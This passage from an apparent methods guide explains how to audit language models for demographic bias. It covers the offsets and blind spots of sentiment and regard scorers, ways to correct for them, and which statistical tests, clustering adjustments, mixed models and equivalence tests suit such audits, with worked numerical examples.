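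Magee and colleagues, also in 2021, tested combinations of identities with 280 prompts, such as "An autistic Muslim man", built from labels for gender, religion and disability. They generated 100 sentences per prompt from each of eight models in the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families, then scored all 224,000 from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) with the DistilBERT classifier. The average score was 0.21 for prompts with "Muslim" and 0.37 for those with "Buddhist". It was 0.22 for prompts with "disabled" and 0.31 for those with no disability label.

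Most of the low scores for combinations could be predicted from the separate labels. Nineteen three-label combinations scored significantly below each of their labels alone, but only two, "A blind Hindu woman" and "A deaf Hindu woman", also scored below every pair of their labels.

Longer sentences tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.23. Sentence length explained about 5% of the variance and was the strongest predictor of negative sentiment in the study. Longer prompts also led to slightly shorter sentences. Magee and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason long labels such as "transgender person" and "with Down Syndrome" scored higher than short ones such as "man" and "blind". Some of the apparent differences between groups could therefore be side effects of length.

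They also found that context could change the ranking. When they put "Once upon a time" before each prompt for the smallest GPT-2 model, the average score rose from 0.26 to 0.41, and "man" went from the lowest-scoring gender label to the highest. "Muslim" remained the lowest-scoring religious label. A gap that persists after such a change is better evidence of an association in the model than one that appears with only one form of prompt.

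Researchers still use these methods, although these models have long been replaced. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) applied BOLD with VADER and a newer regard classifier to models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families, and *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) used VADER with the same cutoffs of ±0.5.

### Identical sentences, different scores

If a scorer treats groups equally, changing only the person in a sentence should not change the score. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested this with 8,640 short sentences. They filled templates such as "The conversation with ___ was heartbreaking" with phrases like "my mom" and "my dad", or with first names common among African Americans and European Americans. Fifty teams in a research competition ran their programs on these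 sentences without knowing the sentences' purpose.

The teams submitted 219 sets of scores, 36 of them for how positive the text was and the rest for the strength of particular emotions. The researchers compared the scores with paired t-tests and a strict correction for the number of tests. Of the 36 sentiment submissions, 22 scored the sentences about women significantly higher and nine scored those about men higher. For race, 29 scored the sentences with European American names higher and four scored those with African American names higher.

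The differences averaged less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the largest for a single pair was 0.34. Even a small consistent offset matters, because averaging over many texts removes random noise but leaves the offset in place.

A scorer could show no significant gender difference on average and still score men and women differently in individual sentence pairs. In the four emotion tasks, the submissions with no significant gender difference had larger differences within individual pairs than the other submissions did. They scored women higher in some pairs and men higher in others, so the differences cancelled out in the average. Most of these submissions also scored ordinary tweets poorly.

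Disability labels can shift scores much more. Narayanan Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, inserted different terms into templates such as "I have a ___ friend" and compared the scores with those for sentences without such a term. Their collection has 1,920 sentences, and an earlier version in Narayanan Venkit and Wilson (2021), *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis*, had 1,126. The table shows the average change in score when a term was present.

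| Type of term | VADER | TextBlob | Google | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical ("hearing loss") | −0.25 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.13 |
| Everyday ("deaf") | −0.05 | −0.21 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Non-disabled ("neurotypical") | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Common adjective ("new") | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

VADER reacted most to the clinical terms, probably because they contain words such as "loss", "disorder" and "depression", which are negative in most other contexts. TextBlob did not respond to those terms but scored the everyday ones lower. It gave "My neighbour is a blind person" a score of −0.50 and "My neighbour is a tall person" a score of 0. So an auditor who compared "person with hearing loss" with "deaf person" would reach opposite conclusions with the two programs, even if the model's text about each was otherwise identical.

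Narayanan Venkit and colleagues conclude that all the scorers were biased against disabled people. But adding any word can change a score, so the fair comparison is between disability terms and other inserted words. In the last row of the table, Google's program lowered its score as much for common adjectives as for clinical terms, so the drop may have little to do with disability. For DistilBERT, common adjectives account for about a third of the drop.

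The researchers repeated the test on real posts from Reddit and Twitter, replacing "disability" and "disabled" with the same sets of terms. VADER's average sentiment score was −0.27 with clinical terms and 0.02 with terms for non-disabled people. The posts were otherwise the same, so the rest of their text cannot explain the difference.

Offsets like these may account for part of some published findings. In *A Disability Lens towards Biases in GPT-3 Generated Open-Ended Languages*, Al Amin and Kabir (2022) had GPT-3 complete 14 short prompts and used DistilBERT to classify the completions as positive or negative. They report that 64.5% were positive with no identity label, 34.3% with "blind" and 29.2% with "deaf". If the scores in the table run from −1 to +1, an offset of −0.15 corresponds to a drop of seven or eight percentage points in the share of positive texts. That would leave most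 of the gap unexplained, unless the offset was much larger for these sentences. Al Amin and Kabir acknowledge that bias in the scorer may have influenced their results and recommend using human judges.

The problem is most obvious when the label is itself an emotional word. Wald and Pfahler compared texts about rich and poor people, and VADER's average for GPT-Neo was 0.427 for the rich and 0.007 for the poor. But VADER counts "rich" as positive and "poor" as negative, and models often repeat words from the prompt. If the two words were rated 2 and −2, an otherwise neutral reply that repeated the label once would score 0.46 or −0.46, a gap more than twice as large as the one in the study. Wald and Pfahler acknowledge this weakness. A separate measure of toxic language showed little difference between rich and poor, which is another reason to doubt the sentiment gap.

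### Do newer scorers avoid the problem?

A language model used as a grader processes whole sentences, so it should not treat "hearing loss" like losing money. The most relevant recent tests cover hate speech rather than ordinary sentiment, but they show that a label can still change the grader's result.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four models on 421 templates, each filled in for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The models, run in September 2026, were DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four had an overall balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless statements) above 95%.

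Even so, changing only the group altered the verdict in 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4 and 6.2% for DeepSeek, compared with 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax. The errors mostly concerned women. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. In their explanations, these two models tended to label a statement about "women like you" as personal dislike, but the same words about another group as an attack on the group. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not eliminate the difference.

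This offset works in the opposite direction from VADER's offset for disability. If a chatbot wrote equally hostile text about every group, auditors who scored the text with Hy4 would find less hostility towards women and might conclude that the chatbot favoured them. An offset in the scorer can also hide a real difference between groups.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) found a similar dependence in a larger set of models. It estimated how strictly each model rated hateful comments and how much that strictness changed with the group being attacked. Of the 126 combinations of model and group, 82 showed a significant change. Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 were the most sensitive to which group was attacked.

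These figures don't apply directly to chatbot answers, which are rarely hateful. But they show that high overall accuracy is not enough to make a scorer trustworthy across groups, and that one modern scorer can be nearly free of a problem that is serious in another. An auditor therefore has to test the particular scorer with the particular labels used in the audit.

Simple templates may not be enough for that test. In *BTC-SAM*, Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write varied test sentences for sentiment programs, then changed the sentences' vocabulary and grammar. The paraphrases revealed biases that the original sentences had not. The paper also cites earlier work in which small edits meant to preserve the templates' meaning changed the measured bias considerably.

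### Accurate text can score as negative

Even a perfect sentiment scorer would give low scores to many accurate texts. An article about cancer has to mention pain and death, and an article about segregation has to mention violence. Compare these two invented replies to a disabled user who asks about applying for jobs:

- "Some employers discriminate illegally. If one rejects you because of your disability, you can file a complaint."
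- "You'll do great! Just be yourself and stay positive."

The reply about discrimination sounds more negative, but it is much more useful. A model trained to equalise sentiment across groups might learn to leave such information out.

In the study by Magee and colleagues, the sentences for "A blind Muslim man" often contained words like "police", "killed" and "attack", while those for "A Jewish woman with quadriplegia" contained "hospital", "surgery" and "cancer". Both sets of words sound negative, but linking Muslims with violence is a stereotype. Mentioning a hospital in connection with paralysis may be ordinary description, or it may reflect a narrow view of disabled people as patients. The score alone can't show which, so someone has to read the texts.

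Topic can also affect sentiment, as it affected the advice in the studies of chat histories. Wald and Pfahler trained copies of GPT-Neo on posts from several online communities. The copies trained on discussions of COVID-19 produced more negative text about most groups. Wald and Pfahler suggest that people who discuss a disease inevitably mention symptoms and death.

One remedy is to compare the model's text with a human text on the same subject. Haq and Saldías used Wikipedia passages, subtracting each passage's score for negative regard from the score of the model's text. If a passage about a historical figure scores 0.40 because it describes persecution, and the model's text scores 0.45, the difference is only 0.05. This correction assumes that the human text is a fair standard. Dhamala and colleagues warn against assuming this of Wikipedia, which has its own biases, and subtraction would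 hide any that the model shares.

### Subtracting the scorer's offset

When a label itself shifts the sentiment score, an auditor can try to measure the shift and subtract it. The usual method is to insert each label into the same template sentences and take the difference between the scores.

Suppose a model writes one sentence to introduce each of two new neighbours, a blind man and a tall man. The scorer uses VADER's formula with a word list that gives "blind" −2 points and "tall" 0 (both values are invented). The other words in each sentence add up to 4. The sentence about the tall man totals 4 and scores 0.72, while the one about the blind man totals 2 and scores 0.46. The model's description of the blind man therefore seems less positive by 0.26.

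The auditor then scores an equally warm template with both labels, such as "The ___ man next door is a wonderful friend". If its other words also add up to 4, the scores are again 0.46 and 0.72, so the scorer's offset is −0.26. The corrected gap is

−0.26 − (−0.26) = 0

The whole gap came from the scorer, but we can infer this only because the template resembles the model's sentences. The next table shows the offset for the same two labels in other kinds of text.

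| Text with one mention of the label | Sum of the other words | Score with "tall" | Score with "blind" | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 0 | 0.000 | −0.459 | −0.459 |
| Warm sentence | 4 | 0.718 | 0.459 | −0.260 |
| Long, polite answer | 20 | 0.982 | 0.978 | −0.004 |

If the auditor had used a neutral template, such as "The ___ man lives next door", the correction would have changed a gap of −0.26 to +0.20, and the model would have seemed to favour the blind man. In a long answer, where the label hardly affects the score, the same correction would create a false gap of about 0.45. Most published templates are short and many are neutral, so an auditor cannot apply an offset measured on them to paragraphs from a chatbot.

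Subtraction also fails if the model repeats one label more often than the other, since each mention adds to the effect. When the model answers a user, the label may appear only in the prompt, so there is nothing to subtract. With a trained classifier, the offset can depend on the wording around the label, as Wang and Song found with "women like you".

A better method is to measure the offset by swapping the labels in the model's own texts. Let *f*(*t*, *g*) be the score of text *t* with label *g* in it. If the model wrote text *a* about group A and text *b* about group B, the gap between them splits into two parts:

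*f*(*a*, A) − *f*(*b*, B) = [*f*(*a*, A) − *f*(*a*, B)] + [*f*(*a*, B) − *f*(*b*, B)]

The left-hand bracket measures how much the label alone changes the score, and the right-hand bracket measures the difference in the writing. Swapping the label in text *b* instead may give a slightly different split, and the auditor can average the two. This method automatically uses the right length, tone and number of mentions. It becomes unreliable when the rest of the text depends on the label, for example when the swap makes a passage about sign language describe a tall man.

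Any estimate of the offset has its own error, which adds to the error in the corrected gap. If the standard error is 0.04 for the raw gap and 0.03 for an offset measured on separate templates, then it is √(0.04² + 0.03²) = 0.05 for the corrected gap. A corrected gap of zero would then be compatible with a true gap of up to about 0.10 in either direction.

### Masking, second scorers and human readers

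Masking the label before scoring avoids the need to estimate an offset. Dhamala and colleagues masked professions, religions and ideologies as well as names. Words that suggest the group, such as "wheelchair" or "mosque", may still affect the score, but masking them too could hide real differences in what the model wrote.

Scoring the same text with a second program can expose errors, especially if the two programs work differently. VADER and TextBlob both use word lists, but they reacted to different disability terms, so comparing them would have exposed some errors. Pairing a word list with a trained classifier is a better check. Their scales differ, so it makes more sense to compare the direction and effect size of the gap than the raw scores. Agreement supports the result but doesn't prove it, because both programs may lower their scores for words like "pain" and "disorder".

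*AccessEval* (2025), an audit of how models respond to queries about disability, combined VADER, a regard classifier and a language model that judged relevance, completeness and accuracy. The combination is sensible, but the three measure different things, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, a response can be gloomy in tone but still respectful and accurate.

*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) reports that sentiment scores for a collection of Reddit comments differed clearly between groups, especially for sexual orientation and race, while regard scores barely differed. The survey suggests that the sentiment scorer may be too sensitive to negative contexts in which an identity comes up, and that the regard classifier may miss subtle harm. Without human labels for those comments, we can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

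Regard is closer than sentiment to what most auditors of text about a group want to measure, but the available classifiers are based on narrow training data. The original was trained on short GPT-2 completions about gender, race and sexual orientation. Dhamala and colleagues therefore did not use it for religion or ideology, and *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* limited it to gender and race. AccessEval used a regard score for disability, which the original training data did not cover, so its regard results need more checking than those from its other two measures.

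*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) applies a later version of the regard classifier to each sentence of a story separately, which suits the classifier because it was trained on single sentences. A flattering stereotype can still get a high regard score, and regard has no obvious meaning in an answer that gives a user advice without describing anyone.

A score labelled "regard" may actually measure sentiment. *Empathetic Cascading Networks* (2025) reports a "Regard Metric", but computes it with a sentiment classifier trained on tweets, as the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative". A low score means that the text sounds negative, but does not necessarily mean that it presents anyone unfavourably.

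The most direct way to check a sentiment scorer is to have people label a sample of the texts without knowing which group each is about, as the annotators did for Sheng and colleagues. The auditor then uses these labels to calculate the scorer's error rate for each group. A scorer that is 90% accurate overall could be wrong on 5% of the texts about one group and 15% of those about another, which would make it unsuitable for comparing them.

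The sample has to be fairly large. With 100 texts per group, an error rate of 10% has a margin of about six percentage points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 20%, an auditor needs about 200 texts per group. It also helps to record whether errors make a text look more positive or more negative, because two groups with the same error rate will still show a false gap if the errors raise one group's scores and lower the other's.

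## Which statistical test fits the data?

The right test depends on whether every group got the same base prompts, how many groups there were, and how many texts the model wrote for each prompt. A test that ignores these facts can miss a consistent difference between groups, or treat thousands of texts from a few prompts as independent observations.

### Twelve word counts, three p-values

Suppose an auditor sends six base prompts to a model, once with label A and once with label B, and counts the words in the answers. Each count here is the average of many runs, because counts from single answers would be noisier.

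| Base prompt | Label A | Label B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 198 | 12 |
| 2 | 150 | 141 | 9 |
| 3 | 320 | 305 | 15 |
| 4 | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| 5 | 260 | 246 | 14 |
| 6 | 180 | 171 | 9 |
| **Mean** | **202.5** | **191.8** | **10.7** |
| **Standard deviation** | **80.0** | **76.4** | **3.7** |

Welch's t-test treats the A and B columns as two unrelated sets of texts. It divides the difference between the means by its standard error, an estimate of how much that difference would vary if the auditor repeated the study:

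*t* = 10.7 / √(80.0²/6 + 76.4²/6) = 10.7 / 45.2 = 0.24

The p-value is about 0.8. Answers to these prompts range from 90 to 320 words, so an 11-word gap between two unrelated sets of six would not be unusual.

The paired t-test subtracts B from A for each prompt and looks only at the differences:

*t* = 10.7 / (3.7/√6) = 10.7 / 1.52 = 7.0

The p-value is now about 0.001. The gap is still 10.7 words, but the standard error has fallen from 45 words to 1.5. Prompt 3 calls for a long answer and prompt 4 for a short one whichever label they contain, and subtraction removes that variation. In general,

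Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

so pairing helps whenever the prompts that get long answers under one label also get long answers under the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the same argument for comparing two models on the same questions, and calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra data.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the pairs, but it replaces the size of each difference with its rank. If the label had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns of signs. Only two of them, all positive and all negative, are as extreme as the result here, so the exact p-value is 2/64, or 0.03. With six prompts it can't go any lower, however large the differences are. With five prompts the minimum would be 0.06. The paired t-test gives a smaller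 p-value because it also uses how similar the differences are in size, but it assumes that they follow a bell curve, and six prompts are too few to confirm that.

The auditor should report a paired result, because Welch's test assumes, wrongly here, that the twelve counts came from twelve unrelated prompts. The report should first state that answers with label A were 10.7 words longer, or about 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 15 words. (Across repeated studies, 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the true value.) Welch's interval runs from −90 to 111 words, which is too wide to be useful.

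Effect sizes diverge for the same reason. Cohen's *d* is 10.7/3.7 = 2.9 with the standard deviation of the differences, and 10.7/78.2 = 0.14 with the pooled standard deviation of the texts. The value of 2.9 shows that the gap is very consistent from prompt to prompt. The value of 0.14 shows that it is small compared with the ordinary variation in answer length, and it is the better guide to whether anyone would notice. If the two columns have similar spreads and a correlation of *r*, the two versions are related by

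*d*(differences) = *d*(texts) / √(2(1 − *r*))

The two versions of *d* agree when *r* is 0.5, but *r* is above 0.999 in the example. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the differences, so their values of *d* can't be compared with those from a study that divides by the spread of the texts.

### What each test compares

The table gives the p-values from six tests of the same twelve counts.

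| Test | Uses the pairs? | What it tests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | No | Whether the two means are equal | 0.82 |
| Mann–Whitney | No | Whether texts in one group tend to be longer | 0.70 |
| Permutation, shuffling all 12 labels | No | Whether the label is unrelated to length | 0.8 |
| Paired t-test | Yes | Whether the mean difference is zero | 0.001 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Yes | Whether the differences are centred on zero | 0.03 |
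| Permutation, swapping labels within prompts | Yes | Whether the label is unrelated to length for a given prompt | 0.03 |

The Mann–Whitney test compares every A text with every B text. Here the A text is longer in 21 of the 36 combinations, or 58%; 50% would mean that neither group's texts tend to be longer. The test suits skewed measures such as answer length when the two groups had different prompts. It can give a significant result even when the medians are equal, although many people describe it as a comparison of medians.

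A permutation test reassigns the demographic labels many times and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one. It doesn't assume that the data are normally distributed, but the reassignment has to match the study design. If the auditor paired the texts by prompt, the test can swap labels only within each pair, and each swap flips the sign of that pair's difference.

Young and Matthews used a sign-flip test in their audit of pain management. When they treated each medical case as one observation, their set of six cases could not produce a p-value below 0.031. They compared seven identities with a reference patient, so no result from those cases could have survived a correction for multiple comparisons. They therefore relied mainly on a second set of 50 cases.

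A bootstrap interval comes from resampling the data. In the example, the auditor draws six differences at random from the six observed, allowing repeats, and takes their mean. The auditor does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the means, from about 8 to 13 words, is the interval. It is narrower than the t-test's interval of 7 to 15 because a simple bootstrap tends to understate the uncertainty in very small samples.

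Because the bootstrap interval describes the mean difference, it can disagree with a Wilcoxon test of the same data. The largest sentiment gap that Amiri-Margavi and colleagues found in Llama's answers had a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.070, but its bootstrap interval ran from −0.44 to −0.05, which excludes zero. An auditor should choose between the two methods before seeing the results.

### Three or more groups

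Analysis of variance (ANOVA) tests whether several groups have the same mean. It computes *F*, the variation between group means divided by the variation within groups, scaled so that *F* is close to 1 on average if the label has no effect. A large *F* indicates that at least one group differs, but not which one. Tukey's test then compares every pair of groups and adjusts for the number of pairs. The Kruskal–Wallis test is the rank-based counterpart of ANOVA and extends the Mann–Whitney test to more than two groups.

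Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, used ANOVA and Tukey's test to compare the formality of climate messages that GPT-4o, Llama-3.3 and Mistral-Large-2.1 wrote for four age groups. The ANOVA found that formality differed by age group for all three models. Tukey's test showed that GPT-4o's messages to 18- to 24-year-olds differed in formality from those to each of the three older groups.

The standard versions of these tests ignore pairing. Each of Islam's models wrote 440 messages, one for every combination of two genders, four age groups, five US regions and eleven themes. Every message to men therefore matched one to women of the same age and region on the same theme, but Islam compared the genders with Welch's test, which ignores these pairs. If theme and region strongly affect the wording, a paired test would have been more sensitive, so the non-significant gender results are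 weaker evidence of no difference than they could have been. For three or more groups with the same prompts, repeated-measures ANOVA and the Friedman test (which uses ranks) account for the matching.

A permutation test can do this too. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise invented résumés under names that signalled eight combinations of race and gender. They analysed 928,568 summaries in 116,071 matched sets of eight, with only the applicant's name differing within each set. They shuffled the names within each set 1,000 times and compared how much the eight average lengths varied before and after shuffling.

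The largest gap between any two groups was 0.23 tokens for GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, 0.32 for Llama and 0.71 for Qwen, in summaries that averaged 85 to 119 tokens. All four results were statistically significant because the sample was so large, but Nghiem and colleagues rightly call the gaps negligible. The models also had to write exactly four sentences, which left little room for larger gaps.

When an audit varies two attributes at once, such as gender and class, it can test whether they interact. Abeliuk and colleagues recommend such crossed designs because a combination of cues may have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. It is a common mistake to conclude that class matters more for men because the class gap is significant among men but not among women. Suppose the gap is 10 words among men and 4 among women, each with a standard error of 4. Only the gap for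 men is significant, but the two gaps differ by 6 words with a standard error of √(4² + 4²) = 5.7, so the difference between them is not significant and provides no evidence of an interaction.

### Comparing whole distributions

Most of these tests can miss a difference in spread, but the Wasserstein-1 distance can detect it. Huang and colleagues used this distance to define fair sentiment. For two samples of the same size, the auditor sorts each from lowest to highest, pairs the values in order and averages the absolute gaps. In the word-count example, the gaps are 5, 9, 9, 12, 14 and 15, so the distance is 10.7 words. It equals the difference in means here because A's count is higher at every position.

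Huang and colleagues wrote ten sentence openings for each of three attributes and filled them with 10 countries, 29 occupations or 34 first names. They sampled 1,000 continuations of each opening and summarised the distances in two ways. Their individual fairness score averages the distance between every pair of countries, occupations or names in the same opening (406 pairs for the occupations). Their group fairness score compares each group's texts with all the texts combined. Since the combined texts include the group's own, this score understates the gap between groups. With two equally large groups, such as men's and women's names, the score is exactly half the distance between them.

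Less obviously, both scores exceed zero even for a perfectly fair model. Suppose half of a model's texts score 1 and half score 0, whatever the label. An auditor who samples 50 texts per label might get 27 texts that score 1 for one label and 23 for the other, a distance of 4/50 = 0.08. That is also the average distance over many repetitions. The sampling errors don't cancel because a distance cannot be negative, whereas a difference in means would average out to zero.

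This noise floor depends on how the scores are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average distance between two samples of *n* texts from the same source is roughly 0.44/√*n*.

| Texts per label | Average distance with no real difference |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.063 |
| 200 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 |

Huang and colleagues' distance of 0.13 between bakers and accountants, based on 1,000 texts each, is about nine times this floor, so it is very unlikely to be noise. In a smaller check in the same study, people rated 50 sentences about designers and 50 about accountants. The distance was 0.333 for the original model and 0.056 for a version trained to reduce bias. If the ratings were spread fairly evenly, an unbiased model would also produce a distance of about 0.056, so this result can't show how much bias remained. The study's main text doesn't include a baseline comparing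 two samples from the same source, which would have made this clear.

An auditor can measure the floor directly by generating two batches from the same prompt and computing the distance between them. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this kind of comparison a null test and uses it to check a method for detecting changes in a model's behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues ran every prompt twice and compared the overlap in wording between different names with the overlap between reruns for the same name. Shuffling the labels among the texts from one prompt gives a floor without generating more text.

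Researchers should also compute the distance separately for each prompt and then average the results, as in the individual fairness score. Pooling the prompts ignores which answers share a prompt. In the word-count example, two sets of six answers from the same source would usually be several times further apart than 10.7 words, so the pooled distance would not reveal that A's answers were longer every time.

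### How much are 1,500 texts worth?

An auditor who runs 30 prompts 50 times each has 1,500 texts per label, but texts from the same prompt resemble one another. The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures how strongly. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. With *m* texts per prompt, the number of independent texts that would give an equally precise estimate of one group's mean is

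effective number = total number / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.6, this is 1,500 / (1 + 49 × 0.6) = 1,500/30.4, or about 49.

| Prompts | Texts per prompt | Total texts | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 | 5 | 150 | 44 |
| 30 | 50 | 1,500 | 49 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 |

Repeating the same 30 prompts can never raise the effective sample size above 50, a limit that 60 different prompts with one text each already exceed. Treating the 1,500 texts as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √30.4, or about 5.5.

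Errors of this kind are common in tests of language models. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Kaplan cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

The independent unit is not always obvious. Two of Kaplan's sets of test questions each contain 180 items, made up of six paraphrases of each of 30 questions, so Kaplan treats the question as the unit. In *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models*, Magee and colleagues compared the sentiment of GPT-Neo and GPT-2 models with a t-test on 224,000 sentences, and got a *t* of 25.8 with 223,998 degrees of freedom. But the sentences came from only four models in each family, so a test of whether the families differ has eight observations.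 Welch's test on the eight published averages gives a *t* of about 3.0 and a p-value of about 0.04. GPT-Neo is still more positive, but the evidence is far weaker than in the original test.

### The arithmetic for a difference

The figure of 49 applies to the mean of one group. For the difference between two labels on the same prompts, repeated sampling is worth much more, because each prompt's typical length cancels out. Miller's formula for the standard error is

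SE = √[(ω² + σ_A²/*K* + σ_B²/*K*) / *n*]

where *n* is the number of prompts and *K* the number of texts per prompt and label. The standard deviations σ_A and σ_B describe how much texts vary when the same prompt is repeated, and ω describes how much the label's true effect varies from prompt to prompt.

Suppose σ is 40 words for both labels and ρ is 0.6 as before. The table shows the standard error of the difference for 30 prompts with 50 texts each, calculated both with this formula and by treating all the texts as independent.

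| Variation in the label's effect (ω) | Correct standard error | Texts treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 words | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 10 words | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 30 words | 5.7 | 2.4 |

When an auditor treats the texts as independent, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error too large and ignoring the clustering makes it too small. The two mistakes happen to cancel in the middle row, but they may not in other data.

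The same formula helps in planning an audit. An audit has an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% significance level if the gap is about 2.8 standard errors. With 30 prompts and ω at 10 words, the smallest gap an audit could reliably detect is 29 words with one text per prompt, 10 words with ten texts, and 7 words with fifty. At that point, adding new prompts is a better use of money than generating more texts per prompt.

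Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a quicker way to remove the noise, unless the auditor wants to study the model at that setting. Suppose a model answers "yes" to various questions with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12. At temperature zero, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every other becomes 0, which raises the variance to 1/4. Repeated runs now agree, but each question becomes a less reliable guide to the average.

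### Averages, clustered errors and mixed models

The simplest way to handle repeated texts is to average them. The auditor computes one mean per prompt and label, then applies a paired test to the 30 differences. Young and Matthews did this in the second of their two studies, averaging the differences within each medical case before testing.

Clustered standard errors allow the auditor to keep all the texts in the analysis. Miller's formula starts with the ordinary standard error and adds a term for texts that share a cluster, which here is a prompt:

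SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/*N*²) Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)]

Here *N* is the number of texts, *s* is a text's score and *s̄* is the overall mean. The sum runs over all pairs of different texts from the same prompt, counted in both orders. If texts from one prompt tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. To compare two labels, the auditor applies the formula to the differences between their scores. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) does the calculation. The method needs a fair number of prompts, and with only six the estimated error can be much too small.

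A mixed model is more work but can handle several kinds of grouping at once, such as prompts and names. For text *k* written for prompt *i* and name *j*,

*y*ᵢⱼₖ = β₀ + β₁*x*ⱼ + *p*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ*x*ⱼ + *n*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼₖ

where *x*ⱼ is 1 if the name signals group A and 0 if it signals group B. The model estimates β₁, the average effect of the group. The other terms are random effects, which the model treats as draws from bell curves centred on zero. *p*ᵢ is how much longer than average the answers to prompt *i* are, *q*ᵢ is how far the group's effect on that prompt departs from β₁, *n*ⱼ is the peculiarity of the individual name, and *e*ᵢⱼₖ is the remaining noise.

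Many analyses leave out *q*ᵢ, which amounts to assuming that the group has the same effect on every prompt. If the effect varies between prompts, the standard error of β₁ will usually be too small, as in the bottom row of the last table.

The term for names matters because adding prompts cannot compensate for having too few names. If names within a group differ by a standard deviation of 5 words, and the audit uses two names per group, the standard error of the gap cannot fall below √(5²/2 + 5²/2) = 5 words, even with a million prompts. Ten names per group would lower this limit to 2.2 words. With only one name per group, no statistical model can separate the effect of the group from that of the name.

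Audits differ in which random effects they include. *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations* (2026) compared the restaurants and products that models suggested to users of different varieties of English, with the question and the random seed as random effects. A mixed model does not always change the conclusion, but an auditor can't know this without fitting one. Haq and Saldías fitted both ordinary regressions and mixed models to their regard scores, with a random effect for each of the 2,186 source texts in the mixed models. Both methods gave an estimated gap of 0.03 between the two language models, with the same confidence interval to two decimal places.

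### How to show that groups get the same treatment

Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.8 for the word counts, even though A's answers were longer for every prompt. A high p-value therefore isn't evidence of equal treatment, because it can also occur when the audit is too small or the test is unsuitable.

To support a claim of equality, an auditor has to choose a margin in advance and then run an equivalence test. The margin is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one of whether the data rule out a difference at or below the negative margin and one of whether they rule out a difference at or above the positive margin. If both p-values are below 0.05, the auditor can conclude that the difference lies within the margin. Equivalently, the auditor can check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the negative and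 positive margins.

Suppose the auditor of the six prompts had chosen a margin of 20 words, about a tenth of an average answer.

| Analysis | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Within 20 words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | 7.6 to 13.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Welch | −71 to 92 | Not shown | Not shown |

The paired analysis shows that the gap is real but small enough to ignore by this standard. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, likewise found significant differences between the two languages for four models, but none was larger than 4.8 percentage points, well within its margin of 10. Welch's test supports neither conclusion about the word counts, so an auditor who used it could report only an inconclusive result.

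With a margin of 10 words, even the paired analysis would fail to show equivalence. Since the margin can decide the result, the auditor has to justify it. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because that was about 0.2 standard deviations. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) allowed 5 percentage points between its best models because 30 to 48 points separated them from the next tier.

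*Relative Bias* (2025) derived its margin from how much a set of baseline models varied. This is convenient when nobody knows how large a difference would matter, but the more the baseline models differ from one another, the wider the margin and the easier it is for a biased model to pass.

A margin based on consequences is easier to defend. Young and Matthews set a margin of one point on a ten-point pain scale, half the change that patients consider important. They acknowledged that this was generous for a study of bias, so they also reported results for margins of a half and a quarter point. In their first study, they found no significant differences in decisions about strong opioids but could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points. They therefore describe that result as no detected difference, not as proof of equal treatment.

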